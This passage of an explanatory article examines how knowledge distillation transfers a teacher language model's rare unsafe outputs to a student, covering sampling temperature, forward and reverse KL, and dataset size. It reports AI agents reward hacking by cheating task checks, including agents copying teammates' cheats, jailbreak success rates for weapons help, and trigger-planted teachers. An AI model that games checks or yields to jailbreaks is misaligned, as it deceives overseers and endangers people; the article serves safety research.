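# Does a student model inherit its teacher's typical safety behavior or its rare failures too?

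## Teachers, students and what counts as typical or rare behavior

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers of large language models use it to get a small, cheap model to behave like a large, expensive one, or to merge several specialized models into one. They also hope the student will inherit the teacher's safety behavior, such as refusing dangerous requests. But teachers are not perfectly safe. If a teacher refuses a dangerous request 99 times in 100, it is not obvious whether the student will learn the refusal, the lapse, both in the same proportions, or something the teacher never did.

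### Why refusal is a rate

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever text it has produced so far, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, give the rule for this step. If the $M$ tokens of the vocabulary have logits $s_1, \dots, s_M$, the probability of drawing token $k$ is

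$$P(k) = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{e^{s_1/\tau} + e^{s_2/\tau} + \dots + e^{s_M/\tau}}$$

with $\tau$ standing for a setting called the temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. A high temperature makes the draw more random. As the temperature approaches zero, the most probable token wins every time.

Because responses are sampled, a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so it refuses with some probability rather than always or never. For example, a teacher that receives the same dangerous request many times might refuse in 99% of samples, answer partly in 0.9% and comply fully in 0.1%. These percentages are its behavioral distribution for that prompt, meaning the probabilities of all its possible responses, grouped by kind. Refusal is the typical (or modal) behavior, the most likely kind of response.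 The partial answers and full compliances make up the tail. The failure rate is the probability that a sampled response is unsafe. In this example, it differs tenfold depending on the definition of failure, from 0.1% if only full compliance counts to 1% if partial answers count too.

Temperature can change the rate of full compliance much more. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose that the first token determines the kind of answer, that there are only three possible first tokens, and that the percentages above hold at temperature 1. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them, so full compliance drops from one in a thousand to about one in a million. Doubling the temperature raises it to about 2.8%. At temperature zero the teacher never complies at all, although its underlying probabilities have not changed.

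### What reaches the student

Distillation predates chatbots. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) worked mainly with classifiers, training a small model on a large model's full set of probabilities instead of on the right answer alone. The probabilities given to wrong answers carry information too. For example, a classifier shown a BMW will hardly ever answer "garbage truck", but it gives that answer a far higher probability than "carrot", which reflects how similar the objects are. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors after ordinary training and 74 when it was also trained to match a larger network, which itself made 67.

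Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its tendency to answer "3" was far too low. When they raised that tendency by a constant, it misread only 14. The teacher's probabilities on other digits had taught the student what a 3 looks like but not how often to answer "3". If something similar holds for unsafe behavior, a student could become able to produce a rare response without matching the teacher's rate of producing it. An experiment on digits is weak evidence about unsafe behavior, but it is a reason to distinguish the ability to produce a response from the rate of producing it.

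Logit distillation applies this method to language models. At each position in a fixed text, the student trains to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In the running example, the teacher's small probability of opening with something like "Sure" is part of the training signal even when the text contains a refusal. But such a small probability may have little effect. Hinton and colleagues noted that probabilities like one in a million have very little influence on the training loss, and they raised the temperature during training partly to increase that influence.

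Sequence distillation trains a student only on text that the teacher has produced. The student therefore never learns from the probabilities behind that text, as Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) stress in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. Developers need no access to the teacher's internals, which helps explain why the method became popular once the strongest models were proprietary. In *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting shift from shrinking networks to using carefully chosen prompts to draw particular skills out of a teacher. With this method, a teacher's rare compliance with a harmful request reaches the student only if it is sampled and left in the training data.

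In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains the motive with a math problem. Once the student has made a wrong step, the teacher's own solution doesn't show what to do next, because it never includes that step. On-policy training instead uses the teacher's probabilities at the point the student has reached. In the running example, this means the teacher's probabilities partway through a compliant response enter the training only if the student starts to comply by itself.

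Methods also differ in how much feedback the teacher gives on each token. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report of a current model, describes a student learning on-policy from seven specialist teachers, with each example going to the specialist for its subject. For each token the student samples, the teacher returns only the log probability it gives that token. Song and Zheng point out that such feedback can lower a bad token's probability without showing which token should replace it. Methods also differ in whether they measure the mismatch between teacher and student by forward KL, which averages over the teacher's outputs, or reverse KL, which averages over the student's. People tend to pair forward KL with teacher-written text and reverse KL with student-written text, but Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tested all four combinations,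 all of which are mathematically possible.

Developers routinely use these methods. Mansurov and colleagues list the smaller Qwen and Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning data, and the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Song and Zheng's representative cases of on-policy distillation include Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4.

### The likeliest string and the likeliest kind of answer

Sequence distillation began in machine translation with Kim and Rush's *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). They wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities over whole sentences, but there were far too many possible sentences to sum over. So they trained the student on a single sentence in place of the full distribution, using the most probable one a search procedure could find. This worked well, even though that sentence held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability for translation between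 German and English, and 2.3% between Thai and English. The rest of the probability was on other sentences, much of it presumably on equally good translations.

The same gap exists for refusals, which a teacher can word in thousands of ways. Suppose our teacher's refusals, 99% of its responses, are divided evenly among 10,000 wordings, so that each has a probability of about 0.01%, while its compliances, 0.1% of its responses, all use one fixed text. That text is then the most likely string, about ten times as likely as any particular refusal, although the teacher refuses 990 times for every time it complies. The case is contrived, but it shows why "typical behavior" has to mean the most likely kind of response. Here, a student trained on the most likely string, following Kim and Rush's method, would learn to comply. Kim and Rush mention drawing random samples from the teacher as an alternative,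 and a student trained on those would mostly see refusals.

### Three things people call rare

An average failure rate of 0.1% can come about in quite different ways. Imagine a test set of 1,000 dangerous prompts.

In the running example, the teacher might comply with each prompt once in a thousand samples. Compliance is then a rare response to an ordinary prompt, and anyone who resamples a single prompt often enough will find it.

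Or the teacher might refuse 999 of the prompts every time and comply with the remaining one every time, perhaps because it is phrased unusually or written in an obscure language. Compliance is then the typical behavior on a rare prompt. Resampling the other 999 prompts would not reveal the failure, however many times it was done, and a student would get a direct example of it only if the developer's training prompts included that prompt or one close to it.

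The third possibility is a failure that needs a trigger. The teacher complies when some cue is present and refuses when it is absent, and one prompt in the set happens to contain the cue. This test gives the same result as in the previous case, but adding the cue to any of the other prompts would make the teacher comply there too. Mansurov and colleagues deliberately built such teachers, except that the trigger caused a harmless refusal instead of harmful behavior. When the trigger was a few common words, their two teachers refused 99% and 100% of the prompts that contained it. The training was also meant to keep their answers to other prompts normal.

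A trigger for rare behavior can arise without anyone planting it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated on a task when working alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When that cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, against 2% of the others. The agents read one another's work but did not train on it, so this is not evidence about distillation. But a developer who chose such a model as a teacher because it rarely cheated alone would have missed the condition in which it often cheats.

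### Failure rates of current models

Current models fail at very different rates. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, which means cheating to pass a task's check instead of doing the task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, at the high end, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, which makes cheating the typical behavior for Gemini 3.8 Flash on these tasks.

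Even the best models have rare failures. The tracker also measures how often one attempt at a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) gets help with chemical or biological weapons. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the figures are 1.4% and 2.9%.

These averages don't show whether a model fails consistently in a few scenarios or occasionally in all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% on reward hacking. A model that cheated every time in one scenario out of 25 and never in the rest would score 4.0%, as would a model that cheated one time in 25 in every scenario. The two would be very different teachers, and to tell them apart a developer would have to look at the results for each environment, which Gray Swan publishes. The measurement is also rough. According to Faisal, each variant of a scenario ran five times, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2%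 to 7.8%.

### Four things that could happen to the student

If a developer trains a student on the teacher from the running example, four outcomes are possible, and each calls for a different response.

1. The student copies only the typical behavior. It refuses the request in practically every sample and the teacher's lapses drop out. This is the happy case, since distillation then cleans up the teacher's behavior and a mostly safe teacher is safe enough.

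2. The student copies the full distribution, failure rates included. Out of a million such requests it would comply fully with about 1,000 and partly with about 9,000. The teacher's measured rates are then a forecast of the student's, and the developer has to repair the teacher, filter its outputs or accept the rate.

3. The student acquires a general disposition, a tendency that affects many kinds of prompt, including kinds that the training data never contained. It might be a broad reluctance to help with harm, which would be welcome, or a willingness to accept harm to reach a goal. Deleting the teacher's bad answers may not be enough here, because some traits can pass through data that looks unrelated to them, such as lists of numbers (researchers call this subliminal learning). The developer has to ask what the teacher is like in general, and not only how it handled the prompts in the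 training set.

4. The student fails in ways of its own. It is often much smaller than the teacher, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that a student without the capacity to fit the teacher's distribution can produce text that the teacher would be unlikely to write. It might learn the wording of refusals without learning to recognize what calls for one, and then comply with a rephrased request that the teacher would have turned down. The teacher's safety record is a poor guide in that case, and the developer has to test the student from scratch.

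One student can show several of these at once, for example by copying refusals faithfully while developing new failures in honesty. An equal failure rate doesn't prove inheritance either, because a student and teacher that each comply with 0.1% of dangerous requests may comply with entirely different ones.

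## How the training objective treats rare teacher outputs

A student learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far its probabilities are from the teacher's. If the student can match the teacher exactly, the choice of loss makes little difference to the final result. A small student usually can't, so the choice of loss affects which of the teacher's behaviors it produces too often or too rarely.

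The two usual measures, forward and reverse KL, are named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler. Write $p(y)$ for the probability that the teacher gives response $y$ to some prompt, and $q(y)$ for the student's probability of the same response. Then

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Both are zero when the student matches the teacher and positive otherwise.

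Sequence distillation uses forward KL even though nobody computes it. When a student trains on a response $y$, the loss is $-\log q(y)$, which falls as the student gives that response more probability. Averaged over the responses the teacher would produce, the loss is

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) = H(p) + \text{forward KL}$$

where $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$ is the teacher's entropy, a measure of how widely its responses are spread. Training the student can't change $H(p)$, so all it can reduce is the forward KL. This holds in expectation and for random samples. A particular dataset may happen to contain none of the teacher's lapses, and Kim and Rush's single most probable sentence is not a random sample at all.

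### What a missing or an extra failure costs

Take the teacher that complies fully with a dangerous request in 0.1% of samples, and count everything else as safe. Four possible students would incur these losses, using natural logarithms (the unit is then called a nat):

| Student's rate of full compliance | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| never | infinite | 0.0010 |
| one in a million | 0.0059 | 0.0010 |
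| 0.1%, like the teacher | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.37 |

If the teacher complies in 0.1% of samples and the student never does, forward KL contains the term $0.001 \times \log(0.001/0)$, which is infinite. The student therefore has to keep some probability on everything the teacher does, which is why people call forward KL mass-covering. Reverse KL weights the corresponding term by the student's own probability, so the term is zero if the student never complies. Dropping the teacher's lapse adds only about 0.001 nats to reverse KL. Complying in 10% of samples adds far more, because the student then often does something the teacher rarely does. A student that can't reproduce everything therefore does best under reverse KL by concentrating on the teacher's common behaviors, or modes, which is why people call reverse KL mode-seeking.

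The second row shows that forward KL can put only weak pressure on a student to reproduce rare teacher outputs. A student that complies a thousand times less often than its teacher has a forward KL of only 0.0059 nats, so it scores as an excellent imitation even though it has almost entirely lost the behavior.

### Why developers turned to reverse KL

Forward KL was the standard choice in early distillation. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, made an influential case for reverse KL in language models. They argued that a large teacher's distribution over texts has many more peaks than a small student can express, so a student that has to cover them all will also put probability in the "void regions", where the teacher puts almost none. They illustrated this by fitting a single bell curve (a Gaussian) to a distribution with several peaks. Forward KL gave a wide bell over all the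 peaks and the gaps between them, and reverse KL a narrow bell on the largest peak.

Gu and colleagues wanted the student to get the main answers right and skip the teacher's "long-tail variants." This could help safety, since a teacher's rare compliance with harmful requests is a long-tail variant too. But the method was on-policy, meaning students trained on their own samples, and small students sometimes produced degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that the teacher scored highly. To fix this, they mixed the teacher's probabilities into the student's during sampling, giving the teacher's a weight of 20%.

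Agarwal and colleagues treated the measure of difference between teacher and student as a separate choice from the source of the training text, and tried several measures between forward and reverse KL. On news summaries, diversity fell steadily as they moved toward reverse KL. Quality often improved, especially at high sampling temperature, but the best measure depended on the task.

### One failure rate for two prompts

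An example shows how each measure affects failure rates. A teacher fails on 0.1% of samples for prompt A and 20% for prompt B. The two prompts are equally common in training, and the student is too limited to tell them apart, so it must use a single failure rate $r$ for both.

Under forward KL, the part of the loss that depends on $r$ is

$$-\big[\,0.1005\,\log r + 0.8995\,\log(1-r)\,\big]$$

where 0.1005 is the average of the teacher's two rates. This is smallest when $r$ equals that average, 10.05%.

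Under reverse KL, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives an average of log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing):

$$\log\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac12\left(\log\frac{0.001}{0.999} + \log\frac{0.2}{0.8}\right) = \frac{-6.91 - 1.39}{2} = -4.15$$

so $r$ is about 1.6%.

Neither student matches the teacher's failure rate on either prompt. The forward-KL student has the same average failure rate as the teacher, but it fails 100 times as often on prompt A and half as often on prompt B. The reverse-KL student fails much less often overall, but about 16 times as often as the teacher on prompt A. A developer who had tested the teacher only on prompts like A would underestimate how often both students fail.

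Averaging log-odds also makes the result very sensitive to the smaller rate. If the teacher failed on A once in a million samples instead of once in a thousand, the forward-KL student's failure rate would barely change, at 10.0%, but the reverse-KL student's would drop to 0.05%. If the teacher never failed on A, the reverse-KL student would never fail on B either.

Reverse KL favors whatever the teacher usually does, whether or not that is safe. If the teacher instead refuses 0.1% of the time on one prompt and 20% on the other, reverse KL produces a student that refuses 1.6% of the time on both and otherwise complies, provided the student must use a single rate. A student that can use a different rate for each prompt will match the teacher exactly, at 0.1% and 20%, under either measure.

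### Do the labels fit language models?

Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024) used that last case to argue, in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, that neither label describes what happens when one language model learns from another. The bell-curve picture assumes continuous distributions and a student that can have only one peak. A language model chooses from a finite list of tokens, and its softmax can produce as many peaks as the list allows. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a single position in the text, the gradient of either loss is zero only when the student's distribution equals the teacher's. In their small simulations, students trained with either loss matched the teacher's distribution within 200 to 250 passes over the data, whatever the shape of that distribution.

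They did find a difference early in training, which matters because real training usually stops early, after 10 or 20 passes over the data in comparable work. Forward KL first fitted the tokens to which the teacher gives high probability, and reverse KL first fitted those to which it gives low probability. This is compatible with reverse KL being mode-seeking, because its largest terms come from tokens to which the student gives much higher probability than the teacher does. In the tail, training therefore starts by removing the student's excess probability.

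The convergence proof lets the student set the score of every token at every position freely. That makes it a proof about the student with two rates. Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, replied along these lines: the two measures share an optimum only if the student has enough capacity and training actually gets there, and in practice neither usually holds. They also pointed to the gradients. For a token $j$ with student logit $z_j$,

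$$\frac{\partial\,\text{forward KL}}{\partial z_j} = q_j - p_j \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{reverse KL}}{\partial z_j} = q_j\left(\log\frac{q_j}{p_j} - \text{reverse KL}\right)$$

Because of the factor $q_j$ in the second formula, a token gets almost no correction when the student gives it almost no probability. Suppose the teacher opens with "Sure" once in a thousand responses and the student does so once in a million. The forward-KL gradient that would raise the student's probability is then about 145 times as strong as the reverse-KL gradient. So even where both measures would eventually restore the rare response, reverse KL might take far more training than anyone does in practice.

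Luong and colleagues found a further effect that bears on refusals. They split reverse KL into two parts, one for the target token against everything else, and one for how the student divides the remaining probability among the other tokens:

$$\text{reverse KL} = \text{KL}_{\text{target or not}} + (1-q_m)\,\text{KL}_{\text{among the others}}$$

Here $q_m$ is the student's probability of the target token. Suppose the target token begins a refusal, and the student already gives it 99% probability, as the teacher does, but divides the remaining 1% among the other tokens differently from the teacher. The student can reduce the second term by correcting that division or by making $1-q_m$ smaller, which means refusing more often. The paper proves that the second term always pushes the target's logit upward as long as the division is wrong. If this carries over from tokens to whole responses, a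 reverse-KL student would fail less often than its teacher, but its remaining failures could match the teacher's poorly.

Their measurements on language models fit this account. Students trained with reverse KL had an average confidence of 0.91, which was higher than the teacher's, while students trained with forward KL averaged 0.75. The share of distinct word pairs in the output was 0.60 with reverse KL and 0.755 with forward KL, but a second diversity measure, which compares outputs with one another, showed almost no difference. The effect on quality also varied a lot between models. Averaged over five benchmarks, reverse KL beat forward KL by almost four points for a small Llama student and by less than 0.2 points for an OPT student.

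The paper is only partly convincing as a reply to Wu and colleagues. One of its simulations compares a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens with one of 50,000, and reverse KL converges much faster on the larger one. But the student in that simulation can set every logit freely, so the result shows a difference in speed without testing the effect of limited capacity. The simulation that does limit the student fits a two-peaked curve with a single Gaussian, which is the example Wu and colleagues had objected to. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *KDFP*, use the same example to explain why they mix the two measures. A fair test needs a student that has a softmax but still can't fit the teacher's whole distribution.

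### A limited student with a softmax

In *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) built a toy model with a vocabulary of 64 tokens and, by default, 2,048 contexts, which stand for the different points a text can reach. Each context $i$ has a fixed list $e_i$ of 128 random numbers and a teacher distribution over the next token. The student computes $\text{softmax}(We_i)$, using the same table of weights $W$ for every context. The student can match every teacher distribution when there are few contexts, but when there are many, a change to $W$ that improves the match in one context worsens it in others, as with the single rate for prompts A and B.

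With few contexts, the two measures produced nearly the same student, as Wu and colleagues would predict. With more contexts, forward KL always produced a student with higher entropy than the teacher, and reverse KL usually produced one with lower entropy. So the familiar labels for the two measures describe softmax students, provided the student can't match the teacher.

Once there were too many contexts, or the teacher spread its probability over too many tokens, reverse KL raised entropy as well. Rewriting it helps to explain why:

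$$\text{reverse KL} = -\sum_j q_j \log p_j \;-\; H(q)$$

The first term is large when the student picks tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability, so reducing it concentrates the student on the teacher's most likely tokens. The second term favors spreading the student's probability over more tokens. If the teacher assigns nearly equal probability to every token, the first term hardly depends on what the student picks, so the second dominates. Zucchet and Linderman proved that forward and reverse KL become the same problem as the teacher's distribution approaches uniform. They saw no such reversal on average in their experiments with language models, though they expect it in some contexts.

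*Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) changes the relative weight of the same two terms. If the first has weight $\lambda$ and the second $1-\lambda$, the best distribution for an unconstrained student is the teacher's with every probability raised to the power $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ and rescaled, which is equivalent to sampling the teacher at a different temperature. Equal weights give a power of 1, which is ordinary reverse KL, and the student copies the teacher. The paper's method increases $\lambda$ where the teacher is confident. For the teacher in the running example and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the formula gives a power of about 200 if the first token determines whether the teacher complies. The 0.1% rate of full compliance then falls to practically zero. Li and colleagues tested the method on instruction following and math,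 so whether it removes rare compliance from a real student is unknown. But the formula shows that an objective can be designed to remove rare outputs, even from a student that could have copied them.

### What the entropy result says about a student

For forward KL, Zucchet and Linderman proved an exact relation. At an optimum, averaged over contexts,

$$\text{student's entropy} = \text{teacher's entropy} + \text{remaining forward KL}$$

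The proof works by multiplying all the student's logits by a number slightly above or below 1, which makes the student slightly more or less confident everywhere. At an optimum this change can't improve the loss, so the student's logits must have the same average whether they are weighted by the student's probabilities or the teacher's. Substituting this equality into the formula for the difference between the student's and teacher's entropies leaves only the forward KL.

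The two-prompt example fits the relation. The teacher's entropy is 0.008 nats on A and 0.500 on B, an average of 0.254. The forward-KL student, which fails 10.05% of the time on both prompts, has an entropy of 0.326. The difference of 0.072 is the remaining forward KL. The reverse-KL student has an entropy of 0.080, less than a third of the teacher's average.

In ordinary training on text, the "teacher" is whatever process produced the data, and under the relation a model's entropy should equal its loss. Zucchet and Linderman found that this holds closely for two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, with up to 32 billion parameters. It held on the data each model had last trained on, but after fine-tuning it no longer held on the pretraining data. The relation only describes a model's entropy relative to its teacher, so the entropy can still fall when the teacher changes. Fine-tuning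 lowered the models' entropy overall because the fine-tuning data was less varied.

The choice of measure stops mattering near the optimum, where both measures have almost the same gradient. This holds only if the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's is close to one on every token. A small average KL doesn't guarantee that, as the example of the student that complies once in a million samples showed. The choice of measure can therefore matter for rare failures even when the student looks almost perfect.

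### Does it matter who writes the text?

Reverse KL is usually paired with student-written text for a mathematical reason. A KL over whole responses splits exactly into a sum of per-token KLs, averaged over text sampled from one of the two models. That model is the teacher for forward KL and the student for reverse KL, so an objective defined over whole responses determines which model writes the text. An objective defined over single tokens can combine either KL with text from either model.

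To find out which choice lowers entropy, Zucchet and Linderman trained a Qwen3 student with 0.6 billion parameters on math problems, using three teachers, both measures and both kinds of text. In all twelve combinations, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. Student-written text raised it slightly, by a third to a half as much as the choice of measure changed it. They ran each combination only once, but the direction never varied. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) shows how much entropy can be lost with the usual pairing. Positions where the model was quite uncertain, with an entropy of at least 1 nat, made up 18.5% of the teacher's tokens but only 6.8% of the student's.

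So a developer can't reliably predict what happens to the teacher's rare outputs just from knowing that training is "on-policy"; they would also need to know which divergence measure it uses. Published descriptions may not be reliable on this point. Zucchet and Linderman found a method whose paper reports reverse KL while its code uses forward KL.

Most implementations also leave out part of the gradient when the student writes the text. They correct each token for its own mismatch with the teacher, but not for its effect on later tokens. If a student opens with "Sure" and continues into a harmful answer, the correction to "Sure" doesn't account for the harm that followed. Once the harmful answer has begun, the teacher may assign fairly high probability to each further word, so those words get little correction. Including the later effects would address this, but it makes training noisy,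 and Zucchet and Linderman connect it with the repeated phrases that Gu and colleagues had to suppress.

### When training cuts off the tail

A vocabulary can have more than 100,000 tokens, so developers often compare teacher and student only on the $k$ most probable ones, as ranked by either model. Zucchet and Linderman distinguish two ways to handle the rest.

With renormalization, training rescales the probabilities of the chosen tokens to sum to 1 in each model and compares only those. The loss gives no gradient on tokens outside the set and doesn't constrain the set's total probability. If $k$ is 16 and sixteen refusal openings are all more probable than "Sure", the teacher's 0.1% probability of "Sure" never enters the loss. The student's rate of opening with "Sure" will then depend on what it learned before distillation and on side effects of the other updates.

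With a tail bucket, training adds up the probabilities of all tokens outside the set and treats the sum as one extra token. The student learns how much probability belongs in the tail but not how to divide it among those tokens. If the teacher's bucket holds 0.9% unusual refusals and 0.1% compliance, a student with those two figures swapped has the same loss.

Jin and colleagues use a third version, which rescales the probabilities of the teacher's sixteen most probable tokens but leaves the student's probabilities unchanged. The loss can then reach its minimum only if the student assigns no probability to any other token. They add this term to reverse KL only where the teacher is uncertain, and they say they use the cutoff partly to avoid training the student on the teacher's low-probability tail.

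In the toy model, these details changed the student's entropy considerably. When the student ranked the tokens, a smaller $k$ with a tail bucket raised entropy early in training, while renormalization left it roughly constant; the pattern reversed when the teacher ranked them. Two developers who both report "forward KL, top 16" may therefore treat the teacher's rare outputs quite differently.

### Where the extra probability goes

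Entropy measures only how spread out the student's responses are, and the extra spread may fall on responses other than the teacher's failures. A difference in entropy therefore doesn't establish that forward KL passes on those failures or that reverse KL filters them out.

Two students can have almost the same output entropy but fail in different ways. Suppose the teacher gives a safe response 99.9% of the time and complies 0.1% of the time, and two students each give the safe response 98.9% of the time. The first student complies in 0.1% of samples, like the teacher, and in the other 1% does something the teacher never does, such as inventing a false safety instruction. The second complies in 1.1% of samples, eleven times the teacher's rate, but has no new kind of failure. Their entropies are 0.064 and 0.061 nats, against the teacher's 0.008. The extra entropy could also be harmless, if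 it came from more ways to word a refusal.

Forward KL averages only over the teacher's responses, so it does little to prevent new failures. If a student moves 1% of its probability to responses the teacher never gives, taking it evenly from the others, the loss is 0.01 nats whichever responses they are. Reverse KL depends on how unlikely the teacher is to give those responses, and moving 1% to one that the teacher gives once in a billion samples adds about 0.15 nats. This difference is the main strength of Gu and colleagues' argument about void regions, and it doesn't depend on the distributions being Gaussian. Zucchet and Linderman likewise conclude from their results on OLMo 2 and Pythia that pretrained models tend to put too much probability on text outside the data rather than being overconfident about the most likely tokens.

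Even a small chance of error at each token adds up over a long response. If a student puts 1% of its probability on bad tokens at every step, about 63% of its 100-token responses will contain at least one. This may help explain a result from the twelve math students. When Zucchet and Linderman sampled at temperature 1 during training, forward KL lowered accuracy below that of the untrained student. At temperature 0.6, all twelve students scored higher than the untrained one. This suggests that the students had learned something useful under either measure, and that random sampling had probably obscured the gains from forward KL.

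## What a finite set of teacher outputs reveals about rare failures

Forward KL averages over everything a teacher might write, but a student in sequence distillation trains on a finite number of responses, and a rare failure may not be among them. If the teacher fails with probability $p$ each time, one response is free of failure with probability $1-p$. For $n$ independent responses these probabilities multiply, so the chance that the whole dataset contains no failure is

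$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

The approximation holds for small $p$. It depends only on $np$, the number of failures to expect in the dataset.

| Teacher's failure rate | Chance of no failure in 1,000 responses | Chance of no failure in 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 36.8% | practically zero |
| 0.001% | 99.0% | 36.8% |

When $p$ is far below $1/n$, the sample almost always contains no failures. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out, such a sample can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

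$n$ counts only the responses that could have contained the failure. If 1,000 of the 100,000 responses in a general dataset answer dangerous requests, the column for 1,000 applies. Repeated prompts can reduce the effective number further. Suppose a developer samples ten responses to each of 100 dangerous prompts. If the teacher complies at random in 0.1% of samples, the chance of seeing no failure is 36.8%. But if it always complies with one prompt in a thousand and never with the others, the chance is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%.

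The number of failures in a dataset is a poor guide to the teacher's failure rate. If a teacher fails in 0.1% of its responses, 37% of datasets of 1,000 responses will contain no failures, 37% will contain one, 18% will contain two and 8% will contain more. A student that copied the proportions in its dataset exactly would have the right failure rate on average, but a particular student could easily never fail, or fail twice as often as the teacher. If the teacher's rate is 0.001%, about one dataset in a hundred will contain a failure, and the failure rate in that dataset will be a hundred times the teacher's.

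### How developers change the distribution before training

The table assumes that developers train on everything the teacher writes at temperature 1. They often don't. Suppose that at a single token the teacher chooses between refusing, with a probability of 99%, and complying, with a probability of 1%. At temperature 0.5, the chance of complying becomes

$$\frac{0.01^2}{0.01^2+0.99^2} \approx 0.01\%$$

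The chance that 1,000 responses contain no compliance then rises from 0.004% to about 90%.

How much a lower temperature reduces rare compliance depends on how the teacher words its refusals. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the probability of each opening and then rescales them to sum to 1. If the teacher complies 1% of the time and has ten refusal openings at 9.9% each, squaring shrinks the refusals too, and compliance falls only to about 0.1%. If it has 99 refusal openings at 1% each, compliance stays at 1%. Where failure is already the typical behavior, a lower temperature makes it more common. For example, a 60% failure rate at one token becomes 69%.

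Truncation deletes unlikely tokens. In top-p sampling, the software keeps only the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total, such as 95%. A refusal token with 99% probability reaches that total by itself, so the teacher can't comply. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) suggest that developers still truncate large models because errors build up in long responses. An odd token makes the following tokens odder, and the text gradually deteriorates. They measured this buildup in models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that it hardly shrank with size on ordinary prose. By their estimate, reducing the error tenfold could take ten billion times as much data. Truncation suppresses these errors, but it also removes the teacher's rare compliance.

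Filtering removes whole responses after the teacher has written them. A teacher that fails 1% of the time produces about 1,000 failures in 100,000 responses. If a filter catches 95% of them and discards nothing else, 50 remain, a rate of 0.05%. The student then imitates a cleaned teacher, with the distribution

$$p_{\text{clean}}(y) = \frac{p(y)\,k(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,k(y')}$$

where $k(y)$ is the probability that the filter keeps response $y$. A perfect copy of this distribution would fail about a twentieth as often as the real teacher.

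But the 50 remaining failures are the ones that look most like good answers, rather than a random selection. Some traits can survive even a filter that removes every visible failure. If the teacher fails on every attempt at some prompt, filtering also removes that prompt from the dataset, so the student gets no example of how to handle it.

### What a selective teacher does to its student

Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, tested how a selective teacher affects a language model. They treated a 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 model as the true source of text and trained a 360-million-parameter teacher on 10 million of its samples. They then sampled from the teacher at four temperatures and trained a new 135-million-parameter student on each set of samples. They also trained one student directly on the source's text.

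Each student received scores for precision and recall. Precision is the average log probability that the source gives to the student's text, and recall is the average log probability that the student gives to the source's text. For both scores, values closer to zero are better.

| Student's training text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher at temperature 0.8 | −0.79 | −4.35 |
| Teacher at temperature 0.875 | −2.24 | −4.24 |
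| Teacher at temperature 0.95 | −3.73 | −4.09 |
| Teacher at temperature 1.0 | −4.52 | −4.05 |
| Source itself | −5.60 | −4.01 |

As the teacher became more selective, the student produced text that was more likely under the source (higher precision) but covered less of the source's range. Cha and Cho see this as the reason distillation works, because a small student does better when it has fewer things to imitate. But precision is high for any predictable text, whatever its quality, so a student that kept repeating one likely sentence would also score well.

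Recall is the sequence distillation loss with its sign reversed, and that loss hardly changes when a rare behavior disappears, so the small drops in recall don't mean that rare behavior survived. The experiment also covered only pretraining, on texts that all began with "The", so it can't show whether a selective teacher removes unsafe answers in particular.

### Why absence from the data does not settle the matter

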